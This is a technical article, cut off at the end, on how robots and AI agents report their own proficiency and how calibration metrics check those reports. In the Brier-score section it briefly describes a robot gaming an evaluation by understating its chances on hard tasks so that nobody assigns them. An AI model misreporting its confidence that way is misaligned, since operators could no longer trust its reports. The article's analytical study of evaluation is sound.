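# Binary, Probability and Graded Assessments of an Agent's Proficiency

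## What an assessment of proficiency states, and its three forms

In robotics and artificial intelligence, proficiency is how well an agent can reach a given goal with a given system in a given environment. An assessment of proficiency is a judgement made either by outside evaluators or by the agent itself. Researchers call the second kind self-assessment, and the agent can make it before, during or after a task. The agent is usually a robot that works with people. Its operator cannot see inside the machine and must decide whether to send it, watch it or do the job another way, using the robot's own estimate as part of the evidence.

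An operator might ask a delivery robot whether it can bring a package across town within 30 minutes. The robot could answer "yes", which is a binary assertion that it is proficient rather than not. It could answer "85 percent", which is a probability score, the stated probability that it will meet the requirement. Or it could give a quality level, which describes how well it will do the task, either as a measured amount ("about 24 minutes") or as a grade ("good" on a scale from poor to excellent). All of these answers can be true of the same robot at the same time. But the operator can't tell from "yes" how close a call it is, from "85 percent" whether late packages will come two minutes late or never, or from "24 minutes" how far the real time may differ from the estimate.

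Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich (2020), in the six-page conference paper *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, work out what an assessment in any form has to be about. They list these three forms in one sentence, without comparing them or advising when to prefer one, and they report no experiment. For judgements made during a task, they consider only the simplest kind, which is whether the agent's actions are taking it closer to its goal.

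### Goal, system and environment

Gautam and her co-authors treat proficiency as always relative to a goal (the outcome the agent should reach), a system (its sensors, actuators and computing resources) and an environment (the world it operates in). A figure of "85 percent" is therefore incomplete on its own. It may hold only for delivering a parcel to the next district on a dry day with a full battery.

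The dependencies behind an assessment of proficiency form a graph with six vertices, in which an arrow from one vertex to another means that the second depends on the first. The goal, system and environment form the bottom layer. The outcome, which is the assessment itself, depends on them through a middle layer made up of the agent's mechanism and its model. The mechanism is whatever encodes the goal for the algorithm, such as a reward, an objective function or a formal task specification. The model is the set of assumptions the agent makes about how the world works, what its actions do and how its sensors relate to the world. The mechanism should match the goal, and the model should match the system and the environment. If a delivery robot minimises distance when the operator cares about time, its mechanism does not fit the goal. If its map shows a bridge that closed last week, its model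 is wrong.

Gautam and colleagues use the graph to trace failures to causes. Their example is an agent that plans with a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The model includes a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. On a long mission, the agent counts what its actions actually lead to. If the counts differ substantially from the table, it reports that its model is probably not good enough for the mission. If they agree and the agent still keeps failing to complete its tasks, the reward is probably at fault, and the agent can ask to watch a human do the job and infer a better reward. All of this applies whatever form the answer takes. A robot with the old map may state a confident "yes", a high probability or a short travel time, and the closed bridge makes each of these answers wrong.

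An assessment also has a span, the range of goals, systems and environments it is meant to hold for. The authors had sat through too many conversations in which people used "proficient" in different senses, and they propose a preposition for each range:

| Proficient … | Goals | Systems | Environments | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | one | one | one | this address, this robot, today's streets |
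| within | one | several | several | this address, also with a worn wheel or in snow |
| across | several | one | one | many addresses, same robot, same conditions |
| over | several | several | several | many addresses, in whatever state and weather |

They admit that the choice of words is somewhat arbitrary, and the table has gaps. For example, it has no preposition for the common case of one goal and one undamaged robot in many kinds of weather. Their count of cases to test is also questionable. They call for 3! (six) configurations for a robot with three known ways to fail, but three faults that can each be present or absent give eight. These objections are minor, and the basic demand still holds. A "yes" that covers a whole span of cases could mean every case, most cases, or the average case, and a probability or a travel time is also ambiguous unless somebody says which cases went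 into it.

### Where the forms run together

Writers on the subject often blur the line between probability and quality. Earlier in the same paper, Gautam et al. define a "proficiency score" as a quantification of "likelihood of success or degree of failure", which are different quantities. A robot that arrives in 31 minutes every day has no chance of meeting a 30-minute limit, but misses it by only a minute. Another robot arrives in 15 minutes nine days out of ten and never arrives on the tenth, so it has a 90 percent chance of success but fails completely when it fails. Either robot could score higher, depending on which quantity the score measures.

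Two years later all three authors joined eight others on a longer survey. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, define a robot's proficiency by four factors: "the probability and extent to which the robot will accomplish the task", a time bound or period, a set of environmental variations, and the standards that apply in the context. The "and" makes probability and extent two parts of one notion. Shortly afterwards, though, they describe the simplest kind of self-assessment as an estimate of the probability that "(or extent to which)" a robot is proficient, and with the "or" one may stand in for the other. (They too speak of three forms, but theirs are steps in sophistication: an estimate, a set of measurements that predict or bound proficiency, and an explanation of causes.)

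Other definitions lean toward either probability or degree. *On Self-assessment of Proficiency of Autonomous Systems* (2019) proposes a probabilistic framework, but its metric is for the degree to which a task is completed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes assessment as finding the degree to which an agent has certain competencies, then derives its indicators from probabilities of doing better than a required result. Two 2023 papers from one research group at Brigham Young University use the same method, which predicts a probability of success, but describe the assessment differently. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) frames the question as how well a robot can perform a task, while *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall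 and Goodrich, 2023) frames it as how likely a robot is to complete one.

The robot in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) simulates its task many times, then separately reports the likelihood of success, the expected time to completion and the action most likely to fail.

The wording of an assessment can also obscure its form. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, compute a simulated delivery robot's confidence that it will beat a target outcome, which can be shown as a number between 0 and 1 or as a label from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". The labels are coarse probabilities, although they look like grades, and they don't indicate how good the delivery will be. The word "confidence" can also mislead. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, had eight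 AI models carry out household tasks in simulation, list which requirements of the task they would meet, and give the probability that the list was exactly right. A model that reports 99 percent confidence may therefore be predicting that it will meet only one of two requirements and fail the task.

### Before, during and after a task

In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) separate assessments by when the agent makes them, a division they took from a US Office of Naval Research funding announcement. The office also funded the work of Gautam, Norton, Cao and their colleagues, which probably helps explain why the division recurs throughout this literature.

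An assessment made before the task is a forecast, used to decide whether to take the job and how to do it. A probability is the natural form for this purpose. In an example from Frasca and colleagues, a robot that can reach a trapped person by two routes should prefer the one with an 80 percent chance of success over the one with a 40 percent chance. When time is the critical measure, a forecast of how long the task will take is more useful. A robot that can knock down a door in 30 minutes may do well to leave fallen beams that would take it two hours to clear. A plain yes or no suits the decision to accept or decline the task. Norton and colleagues point out that past results can inform any of these forecasts, provided the robot can tell how the old tasks relate to the new one.

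Once the task is under way, the robot can measure the share of sub-tasks completed as a quality level, while the rest of the result remains a forecast that needs revising. A binary judgement works as an alarm at this stage. The advance assessment becomes outdated as the task proceeds. In one of the experiments by Conlon and colleagues, the craters and dust zones on the route changed position ten time steps after departure. An agent that reassessed its chances whenever its observations differed sharply from its predictions made significantly more deliveries than one that kept its first estimate. The two agents did not differ when the obstacles stayed in place.

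After the delivery, the natural reports are a fact, that the package arrived in time, and a measurement, that it took 27 minutes. A probability adds nothing if everyone can check the time. It still makes sense when nobody can check the result immediately, which is why Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked language models how likely a finished software patch was to be correct in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). An agent's own account of a finished task can also be wrong. The models that Yang and colleagues tested still generally overestimated how much they had completed, even when they could see the final observation and the full history of their actions.

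### The performance standard

The "yes" and the 85 percent both depend on the 30 minutes. Such a line between acceptable and unacceptable results is a performance standard, and Cao and colleagues count it among three things a robot needs before it can assess itself. The others are algorithms capable of doing the task at all, and an estimate of its own performance to hold against the standard. For tasks that they judge by completion time C, with a limit T_bound, they write the standard as a function:

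G(C) = true if C ≤ T_bound, and false otherwise.

C is uncertain until the task ends, so G is uncertain too, and the probability that G is true is the probability score. The robot declares that it will succeed if this score is at least θ, the assertion threshold. Unlike T_bound, which is in minutes and determines what counts as success, θ is a probability and determines how sure the robot must be before it says yes. For the same trip, with an 85 percent chance of arriving within 30 minutes, the delivery robot answers "yes" if θ is 0.8 and "no" if θ is 0.95.

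Someone has to choose the standard, and Israelsen and colleagues leave that choice to an evaluator outside the agent. In a simulated navigation task, Cao and colleagues set time limits of 60, 150, 300 and 220 seconds for four mazes because the distances differed. "Proficient" therefore meant something different in each maze, and a reader who saw only the verdicts could not compare them. A measured amount, such as 24 minutes, avoids this problem because it is the same whatever limit the customer would accept. Grades still depend on a chosen standard, since someone must set the lower and upper limits of "good".

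The same performance can score very differently depending on how strict the standard is. Yang and colleagues report both a success rate, which counts only the tasks in which the agent met every requirement, and mean completion, the average share of each task's requirements that it met. An agent that met three out of four requirements on every task would have a success rate of 0 percent and a mean completion of 75 percent.

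### One attempt and a general claim

Suppose the package arrives after 27 minutes. The attempt met the standard, but one attempt, whether on time or late, does not establish whether the robot is proficient. Norton and colleagues distinguish performance from proficiency and say that a robot that performs badly should determine whether it lacked the ability or met with circumstances outside its control. People routinely infer proficiency from performance when they judge each other. Israelsen and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that this habit of "generalizing from a performance to a competence" does not carry over to AI systems.

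*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) formally separates three levels. A single attempt either succeeds or fails. On a particular task, the agent has a fixed success probability, which is generally unknown but can be estimated from repeated attempts. A general claim about the agent concerns the average of these probabilities across a population of tasks. In the paper's numerical example, an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time on one task and 80 percent on another, and the first makes up three quarters of the work. If these tasks are deliveries to two addresses on the delivery robot's round, its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. An operator who applied that figure to today's package would substantially overestimate the chance of success at the first address and underestimate it at the second.

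The levels also differ in what evidence can establish. For an average over M randomly drawn tasks with N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the estimate as (τ² + v/N)/M, where τ² measures how much the success probabilities differ between tasks and v is the average variance of a single attempt on a given task. Repeating the tasks shrinks only the second term. With the numbers above, trying ten randomly drawn deliveries once each estimates the 35 percent average with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Repeating the same ten deliveries can reduce the error only to about 8 points, because the remaining error comes from not testing other deliveries. A claim to be proficient "across" or "over" a range thus needs more variety in the tasks, and repeats cannot correct a selection that does not represent the work.

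## What each form keeps and what it leaves out

Before a robot sets out on a delivery, a range of results is possible, each with a probability that depends on the task and the conditions. These results and their probabilities make up the outcome distribution. A "yes", a probability score and a quality level are all calculated from it.

Write Q for the result, on a scale where more is better, and q* for the performance standard. The probability score adds up the probabilities of all results that meet the standard:

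p = P(Q ≥ q*).

The binary assertion is "yes" if p is at least the assertion threshold θ and "no" otherwise. Shorter delivery times are better, so Q is the negative of the delivery time, a 30-minute limit becomes q* = −30, and a lost package ranks below any delay. The true-or-false function that Cao and colleagues apply to completion times is a special case.

A quality level comes from the same distribution but doesn't use p. It may be a single summary of Q, such as the mean, the median (the middle result when all are put in order) or the most likely grade, or it may be the full set of probabilities, one for each grade. Gautam and colleagues refer only to "a degree or quality level" and don't choose among these options, which behave quite differently.

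### Three delivery robots

Robot A delivers in 20 minutes 90 percent of the time and in 32 minutes otherwise. Robot B delivers in 29 minutes 90 percent of the time and otherwise loses the package. Robot C always takes 28 minutes. The customer grades a delivery 4 if it arrives within 25 minutes, 3 if it arrives within 30, 2 if it is late and 1 if it never comes.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
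| p with a 25-minute standard | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| p with a 30-minute standard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| p with a 35-minute standard | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| "Proficient" at 25 / 30 / 35 minutes, θ = 0.8 | yes / yes / yes | no / yes / yes | no / yes / yes |
| Probability of grades 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Mean grade | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Median grade | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With a limit of 30 minutes, A and B both score 0.9 and both count as proficient. The operator cannot tell from either answer that A fails by being two minutes late and B fails by losing the package. If the limit is cut to 25 minutes, A keeps its 0.9 but B drops to zero, because B's usual run is now too slow. If it is raised to 35 minutes, A's slow run becomes a success and its score rises to 1, while B stays at 0.9 because a lost package fails under any time limit. A robot that reported p for every possible standard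 would in effect report its whole outcome distribution.

The mean grades of A and B differ by a full point. The median does not distinguish B from C, because both have a median grade of 3, even though only B ever fails.

### Working backwards

An operator who gets a "yes" at θ = 0.8 knows that p is between 0.8 and 1. A "no" is less informative because it covers every p below 0.8. At 25 minutes, robot B has no chance of success and gets a "no", but a robot with a 79 percent chance would get the same answer.

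The probability p does not determine the mean grade either. If a robot meets the 30-minute standard with probability 0.9, its successes could all earn a 3 or all earn a 4, and its failures could all earn a 1 or all earn a 2. Its mean grade can therefore be anything from 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Robots B and A are at opposite ends of this range, so their mean grades differ as much as is possible for two robots with the same p.

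Conversely, a mean grade of 2.8 fits any p from 0.4 to 0.9. A robot with a p of 0.4 has the same average as B if it arrives within 25 minutes 40 percent of the time, arrives late the other 60 percent, and never loses anything.

A median grade of 3 or better means that p is at least 0.5, so the binary answer at θ = 0.5 is "yes". For other values of θ, the robot can similarly report the shortest time limit it would meet with probability at least θ. At θ = 0.8, that limit is 20 minutes for A, 29 for B and 28 for C, and the robot is proficient at any limit at least that long. At θ = 0.95, it is 32 minutes for A, and B has no such limit. The shortest limit is a more useful summary than the mean for an operator whose θ is fixed but whose customers want different delivery times.

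A probability score and a single grade each omit information that the other contains. A probability for every grade contains both. Adding the probabilities of grades 3 and 4 gives p at 30 minutes, and the mean and median can also be calculated. But grade probabilities contain less information than the full distribution. Grade 2 covers both a two-minute delay and a three-hour delay, so A's grade probabilities can't give the probability that A meets a 35-minute limit. They give p only for standards that fall on a boundary between grades.

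### Success rates and progress scores from the same runs

How outside evaluators define success determines whether they can convert between forms. In its tests of robot-control models, *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) gives each trial a progress score between 0 and 1 according to the stage the robot reached. It reports both a success rate and an average score, as in the evaluation by Yang and colleagues. A trial is a success only if it scores exactly 1, which makes success a threshold on the graded scale, as in the derivation above. Anyone who has the list of scores can therefore recompute the success rate.

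*RoboChallenge* (2025) tests control models on real robots. A run can earn up to ten points for the stages of a task and loses half a point for each retry. A robot can therefore succeed with a very low score if it needs very many retries, or fail at the last step with a high one. No cut-off on these scores reproduces the success rate, even with a complete table of them, so the evaluators have to publish both.

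The information a success rate leaves out can be very useful for comparing agents. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares robot policies (the programs that turn what a robot senses into actions) using runs from an existing evaluation, RoboArena, scored both as plain successes or failures and with partial credit for progress. With partial credit, the comparison needed fewer trials on average and separated all the policies, and the scoring took almost no extra work. Some of the gain may come from the statistics, because different tests were used for the binary and partial-credit data.

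*RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark for robot manipulation, calls binary success alone an incomplete measure, and its metrics of fluency, precision and coordination expose differences that success rates hide. Yet of all its metrics, success rate varied most from policy to policy. This seems at first to be at odds with *Beyond Binary Success*, but *RoboEval* measures variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which favours metrics with low averages, as success rates on hard tasks tend to have. It also compares success with other aspects of behaviour, such as collisions, whereas *Beyond Binary Success* compares it with a finer measure of the same achievement.

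### The standard and the threshold

A binary assertion depends on both q* and θ, but a listener is usually told neither. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) shows how much q* can matter. Its simulated drone has 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as it can. In 25 missions in calm air, it almost always visited three. The drone reports "very bad" confidence for visiting four or more targets and "very good" confidence for three or more. In a wind of 7 metres per second, the average falls only to 2.5 targets, but individual missions range from none to four, and the confidence for three or more drops to "fair". The confidence for four or more is still "very bad", so someone who asked only about four would learn nothing about the wind's effect.

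A probability score removes θ from the answer and leaves the decision to the listener, but it still depends on q*, which may be hard to spot. In an online experiment reported in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had simulated robots make statements such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Here q* was a total reward of at least 0. A robot earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for driving into a crater and lost one for every move, so a trip of much more than 100 moves fell below the standard even if the robot reached the goal. The statements shown to participants mentioned the goal but no limit on moves. Conlon and his co-authors chose the standard for the study, and note that in real operations the user would choose it.

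The right θ depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the value that best separates a robot's past successes from its failures can be the wrong choice. *Correction: Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* (2014) distinguishes two values that doctors call a threshold. One is the value of a risk factor that best divides the patients in a study by whether they died, and it generally lands near the middle of whatever group the researchers recruited. The other is the value at which a doctor should intervene, which depends on how well patients do after the intervention and changes as treatment improves. For the delivery robot, θ similarly depends on what the operator would otherwise do with the package, which the record of past deliveries doesn't show.

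### Cut points, words and unequal steps

Grades need more choices than the other forms, because someone has to decide how many there are, where each begins and what to call it. The drone's labels show all of this at work. The drone doesn't grade its missions directly. It sorts the simulated results into ranked classes z, takes the lowest acceptable class z* as its standard, and computes

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) over classes at or above z*,

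L = Σ (z* − z) P(z) over classes below z*,

score = (U − L) / (U + L).

The score runs from −1 to 1. Results further from the standard count for more, so the score combines probability with degree. With the customer's grades as classes and z* = 3, robot A has U = 1.8 and L = 0.1, which gives 0.89. Robot B has U = 0.9 and L = 0.2, which gives 0.64, and C scores 1. The score distinguishes all three robots, which neither p nor the median grade could do.

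But a graded score can't be converted back into the probabilities of the outcomes either. A robot that earns grade 3 on nine deliveries out of eleven and is merely late on the other two also scores 0.64. Another that arrives within 25 minutes one time in three, and late otherwise, scores 0, which counts as "fair". Conlon and colleagues explain "fair" as an even chance of success, but this robot's chance is one in three. The label "very good" can mislead in the same way. In calm air, the drone gives that label to its chances of finishing with at least 40 percent of its battery. Its forecasts of remaining battery have a mean of 52 percent and a standard deviation of 23. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about three missions in ten would end below 40 percent.

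The cut points also differ between papers by the same researchers. On the scale from −1 to 1, "very good" starts at 0.75 in the 2022 experiment and at 0.5 in the 2025 drone paper, so a score of 0.64 would be "good" in the 2022 experiment and "very good" in the 2025 paper. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) also starts "very good" at 0.75, but on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores on that scale are the older scores with 1 added and the result halved, its 0.75 equals 0.5 on the older scale, which matches the 2025 cut point rather than the 2022 one.

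Verbal grades can mean different things on different scales and to different people, as surveys of self-rated health show. *Socioeconomic inequalities in self-rated health* compares Japan and 32 European countries, where the answers run from "very good" to "very bad", with the United States, where they run from "excellent" to "poor". "Good" is the second-best of five answers in the first group but the third-best in the United States. The study therefore merges "excellent" and "very good" for the Americans. People given the same list may also read it differently. In *Exploring self-rated health among adolescents*, some participants took "Neither good, nor bad" to mean normal, while others took it to be negative or to mean a passive state. None of this research concerns robots, but an operator who reads "fair confidence" on a screen has to interpret the same sort of word.

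Grades 4, 3, 2 and 1 put results in order, which is all the median needs. Taking the mean also assumes that the steps between grades are the same size. Here that makes the difference between a late package and a lost one equal to the difference between arriving within 25 minutes and arriving within 30, which few customers would accept.

Replace the numbers with any values v4 > v3 > v2 > v1 that keep the order. Robot A then has a higher mean than C only if

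0.9 (v4 − v3) > 0.1 (v3 − v2).

If the steps between grades are equal, A has a higher mean than C, 3.8 to 3. If the step from late to on time is worth more than nine times the step from on time to early, C has the higher mean. A hospital waiting for blood might well value the steps that way. C has a higher mean than B under any numbering that keeps the order of the grades, because C's grade is never lower than B's and is sometimes higher.

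The steps between grades on verbal scales are uneven when measured. *Intervals between response choices on a single-item measure of quality of life* compared older people's overall ratings with their scores on a more detailed questionnaire. The five grades were in the expected order, but "very good" and "excellent" were closest together and "fair" and "good" were furthest apart. Robot progress scores are often calculated as if the steps were even. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, each stage of making iced tea is worth a sixth of the score and each stage of inserting a USB plug is worth half. A score of 50 percent therefore represents three stages of making iced tea but only one of inserting the plug. Reporting the share of trials that reached each stage would avoid this problem, since it requires only that the stages have an order.

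### Proficiency as a metric without a standard

The metric for degree of completion that Petar Djurić and Pau Closas propose in *On Self-assessment of Proficiency of Autonomous Systems* is, by that description, a quality level. The formula is more specialised. Guerra, Guidi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Model Proficiency in Autonomous Agents*, a follow-up with Djurić as a co-author, restate it for an agent that uses a model M to predict its next measurement y_t from the earlier ones:

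P_t(M) = −E[ ∂² ln f(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}; M) / ∂y_t² ].

Here f is the probability density that the model assigns to the next measurement. The second derivative measures how sharply the logarithm of f curves around its peak, so a model that predicts a narrow range for the next measurement has high proficiency. If the prediction is a bell curve with variance s², the formula reduces to 1/s². A predicted distance with a standard deviation of half a metre gives a proficiency of 4, and a standard deviation of two metres gives 0.25. When the model is correct, no prediction of that measurement can have a mean squared error below 1/P_t.

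The metric rewards predictability and doesn't use q* or θ. Scoring delivery robots by the inverse variance of their delivery times would put Robot C, whose times never vary, ahead of A, which usually arrives eight minutes earlier but whose times have a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes. A robot that always took 50 minutes would score as well as C. The metric therefore matches "degree of completion" only when the task is to predict or track something, as in these papers' simulations.

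It also relies on the agent's own model. Guerra and her co-authors simulated measurements with a constant offset of 100 and compared two models that differed only in whether they allowed for it. Both models had the same proficiency, because an offset moves the peak of the prediction without changing its width, but their errors were different. In another test, the model with the highest proficiency of five models assumed a sensor a hundred times less responsive than the real one. Its mean squared error was about a hundred times what its proficiency implied.

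Their remedy is to use the actual squared error e² to calculate |1/P_t − e²| / (1/P_t), which is close to zero when the errors are about as large as the model predicts. *Model Proficiency in Centralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Guerra, Guidi and colleagues, 2025), which Djurić and Closas co-wrote, applies the same correction to four agents that track a moving target together. It also tests whether the measurements fit the model's predictions, and suggests reading the test's p-value as a metric of proficiency. The p-value is between 0 and 1 but is unrelated to the probability score. A low p-value means that the model fits the data badly, but even a delivery robot whose model fits perfectly may be certain to arrive late.

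## How each form is checked against results

To check a robot's yes-or-no answers, an evaluator has to send it out even when it answers "no". Suppose robot E carries 100 packages on these terms. It answers "yes" for 80 and "no" for 20, and 90 packages arrive within the limit. Every answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Package arrives in time | Package is late or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot answered "yes" | 76 hits | 4 false alarms |
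| Robot answered "no" | 14 misses | 6 correct rejections |

The terms "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate" come from signal detection theory, and the signal here is success. The hit rate is the share of successes for which the robot answered "yes", which was 76 out of 90, or 84 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of failures for which it answered "yes", which was 4 out of 10, or 40 percent.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that turned out right, is 82 percent for E. Robot D, which answers "yes" to everything, scores 90 percent on the same packages because nine tasks in ten succeed. D's answers don't help anyone choose among packages, since its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 percent.

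Accuracy also penalises E for applying its assertion threshold correctly. E's θ is 0.8, and it answered "no" on 20 tasks that each had a 0.7 chance of success. As expected, 14 of them succeeded, and each of those counts as an error. Accuracy is highest with θ = 0.5, so it is a poor measure for an operator with reasons to set θ higher. A better check compares the success rate after each answer with θ. E's success rate is 95 percent after "yes", which is correctly above the 80 percent threshold, and 70 percent after "no", which is correctly below it.

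In ordinary use, nobody sends the robot on tasks it has declined, so the two cells in the bottom row stay empty. The records can then confirm or refute only the "yes" answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose E's answers came from stated probabilities of 0.95 for 80 packages and 0.7 for the other 20, while D stated 0.9 for every package. Both robots are calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines predictions as calibrated if a fraction p of those made with confidence p are correct. D delivered 90 of its 100 packages, and E delivered 76 of the 80 it rated at 0.95 and 14 of the 20 it rated at 0.7. But an operator with time for only half of the packages can't use D's probabilities to decide which half to send.

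D lacks discrimination. To measure it, an evaluator lowers θ step by step from 1 to 0 and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step. The area under the resulting curve, called the AUROC, is 1 if every success received a higher probability than every failure. It is 0.5 if the probabilities are unrelated to the results. The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with half credit for ties. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) writes it that way:

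AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities stated for the success and the failure. D always ties and scores 0.5. E's 90 successes and 10 failures make 900 pairs, of which 456 are in the right order and 388 are tied, so E scores 0.72.

Leaving out the half credit for ties can change the scores. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) prints a formula that counts only the pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. Taken literally, it would give D a score of 0 and E a score of 0.51. Ties are common when language models state their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers to test questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78 and 92 percent of its reports.

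Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Suppose robot F states exactly half of E's probabilities, 0.475 and 0.35. Its numbers are far too low, but they rank the packages just as E's do, so its AUROC is also 0.72. An operator with a record of past deliveries could double them. Yang and colleagues apply a more flexible correction to their household agents, replacing each stated confidence q with σ(a · logit(q) + b), where σ is the inverse of the logit function and a and b are chosen from past results. As long as a is positive, the correction preserves the order of the reports, so the AUROC for that set doesn't change. Before any correction, the AUROC of the eight models' confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, so rescaling might make the best of these models quite useful but could do little for the worst.

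### Expected calibration error and its bins

The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error or ECE, sorts predictions into bins by stated probability. Within each bin it takes the gap between the success rate and the mean stated probability, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|.

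Cao and colleagues use ECE and AUROC together to evaluate their self-assessing robots.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a robot states a success probability of 0.82 for half of its tasks, all of which succeed, and 0.88 for the other half, of which 70 percent succeed. With ten equal bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The mean stated probability and the success rate are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.18. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so splitting bins can raise the ECE but never lower it.

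Dai and Wang show how the choice of bins changes the ECE on real reports. For the same set of answers and stated confidences from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a test of general knowledge, the ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051. The confidence scales they compared ranked in the same order whatever the number of bins, so comparisons that use the same bins are safer than the absolute figures.

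Small samples push the ECE up. If a robot's true chance is exactly 0.9 and it states 0.9 for ten tasks, the observed rate will usually differ from 0.9 by luck, and the ECE will average about 0.07. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias of a squared version of the ECE becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. One rule it cites makes the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the bins takes eight times as much data.

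### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score for stating r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The robot has no control over the first term, and the second is zero only if r = p. For a package with a true chance of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Stating 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Averaging the plain distance between r and y would instead favor certainty, which would score 0.30, while the honest 0.7 would score 0.42.

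A score is strictly proper if only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such scores encourage forecasters to make careful assessments and to be honest. This works only if the evaluator scores every report. If only attempted tasks count, a robot can protect its average score by reporting a low probability of success on difficult tasks, so that nobody assigns it those tasks.

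The logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists beside the Brier score, is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A robot that states a 100 percent chance of success and fails once receives an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier penalty for one task is at most 1.

| | Robot D | Robot E | Robot F |
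|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.9 | 0.95 or 0.7 | 0.475 or 0.35 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.285 |

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the score. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy tasks from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. The last term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three robots. D has no penalty and no credit. E and F both have a credit of 0.01, but F also has a penalty of 0.205.

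E's advantage over D looks tiny, although E can pick out a group of packages that fails six times as often as the rest. When most tasks succeed, a constant forecast already has a low Brier score, so other forecasts need to be compared with it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which uses such scores as training rewards, attributes much of its agent's improvement in ECE and Brier score to the agent learning its average success rate.

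*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example in which calibration alone would favour the wrong agent. One code-review agent gives every submission 70 percent confidence, while another gives correct submissions 95 percent and incorrect ones 30 percent. The second agent is not well calibrated by the usual definition, though the paper describes it that way, because the submissions it rates at 95 percent are always correct and those it rates at 30 percent never are. If 70 percent of the submissions are correct, the second agent's ECE is 0.125 and the constant agent's is zero. The second agent has the better Brier score, 0.03 against 0.21.

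### Scoring grades and measured amounts

If a robot gives a probability for each of several ordered grades, its score should account for how far off a wrong grade is. Suppose a package arrives in 22 minutes, which earns the customer's top grade of 4. One robot had given grades 4 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each. Another had given 0.5 each to grade 4 and grade 1, which means a lost package. The Brier score for several categories, which adds up the squared errors for all the grades, is 0.5 for both robots, even though grade 3 is closer to the result than grade 1.

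The ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, distinguishes the two forecasts. For K grades it is

RPS = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (F_k − O_k)², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1,

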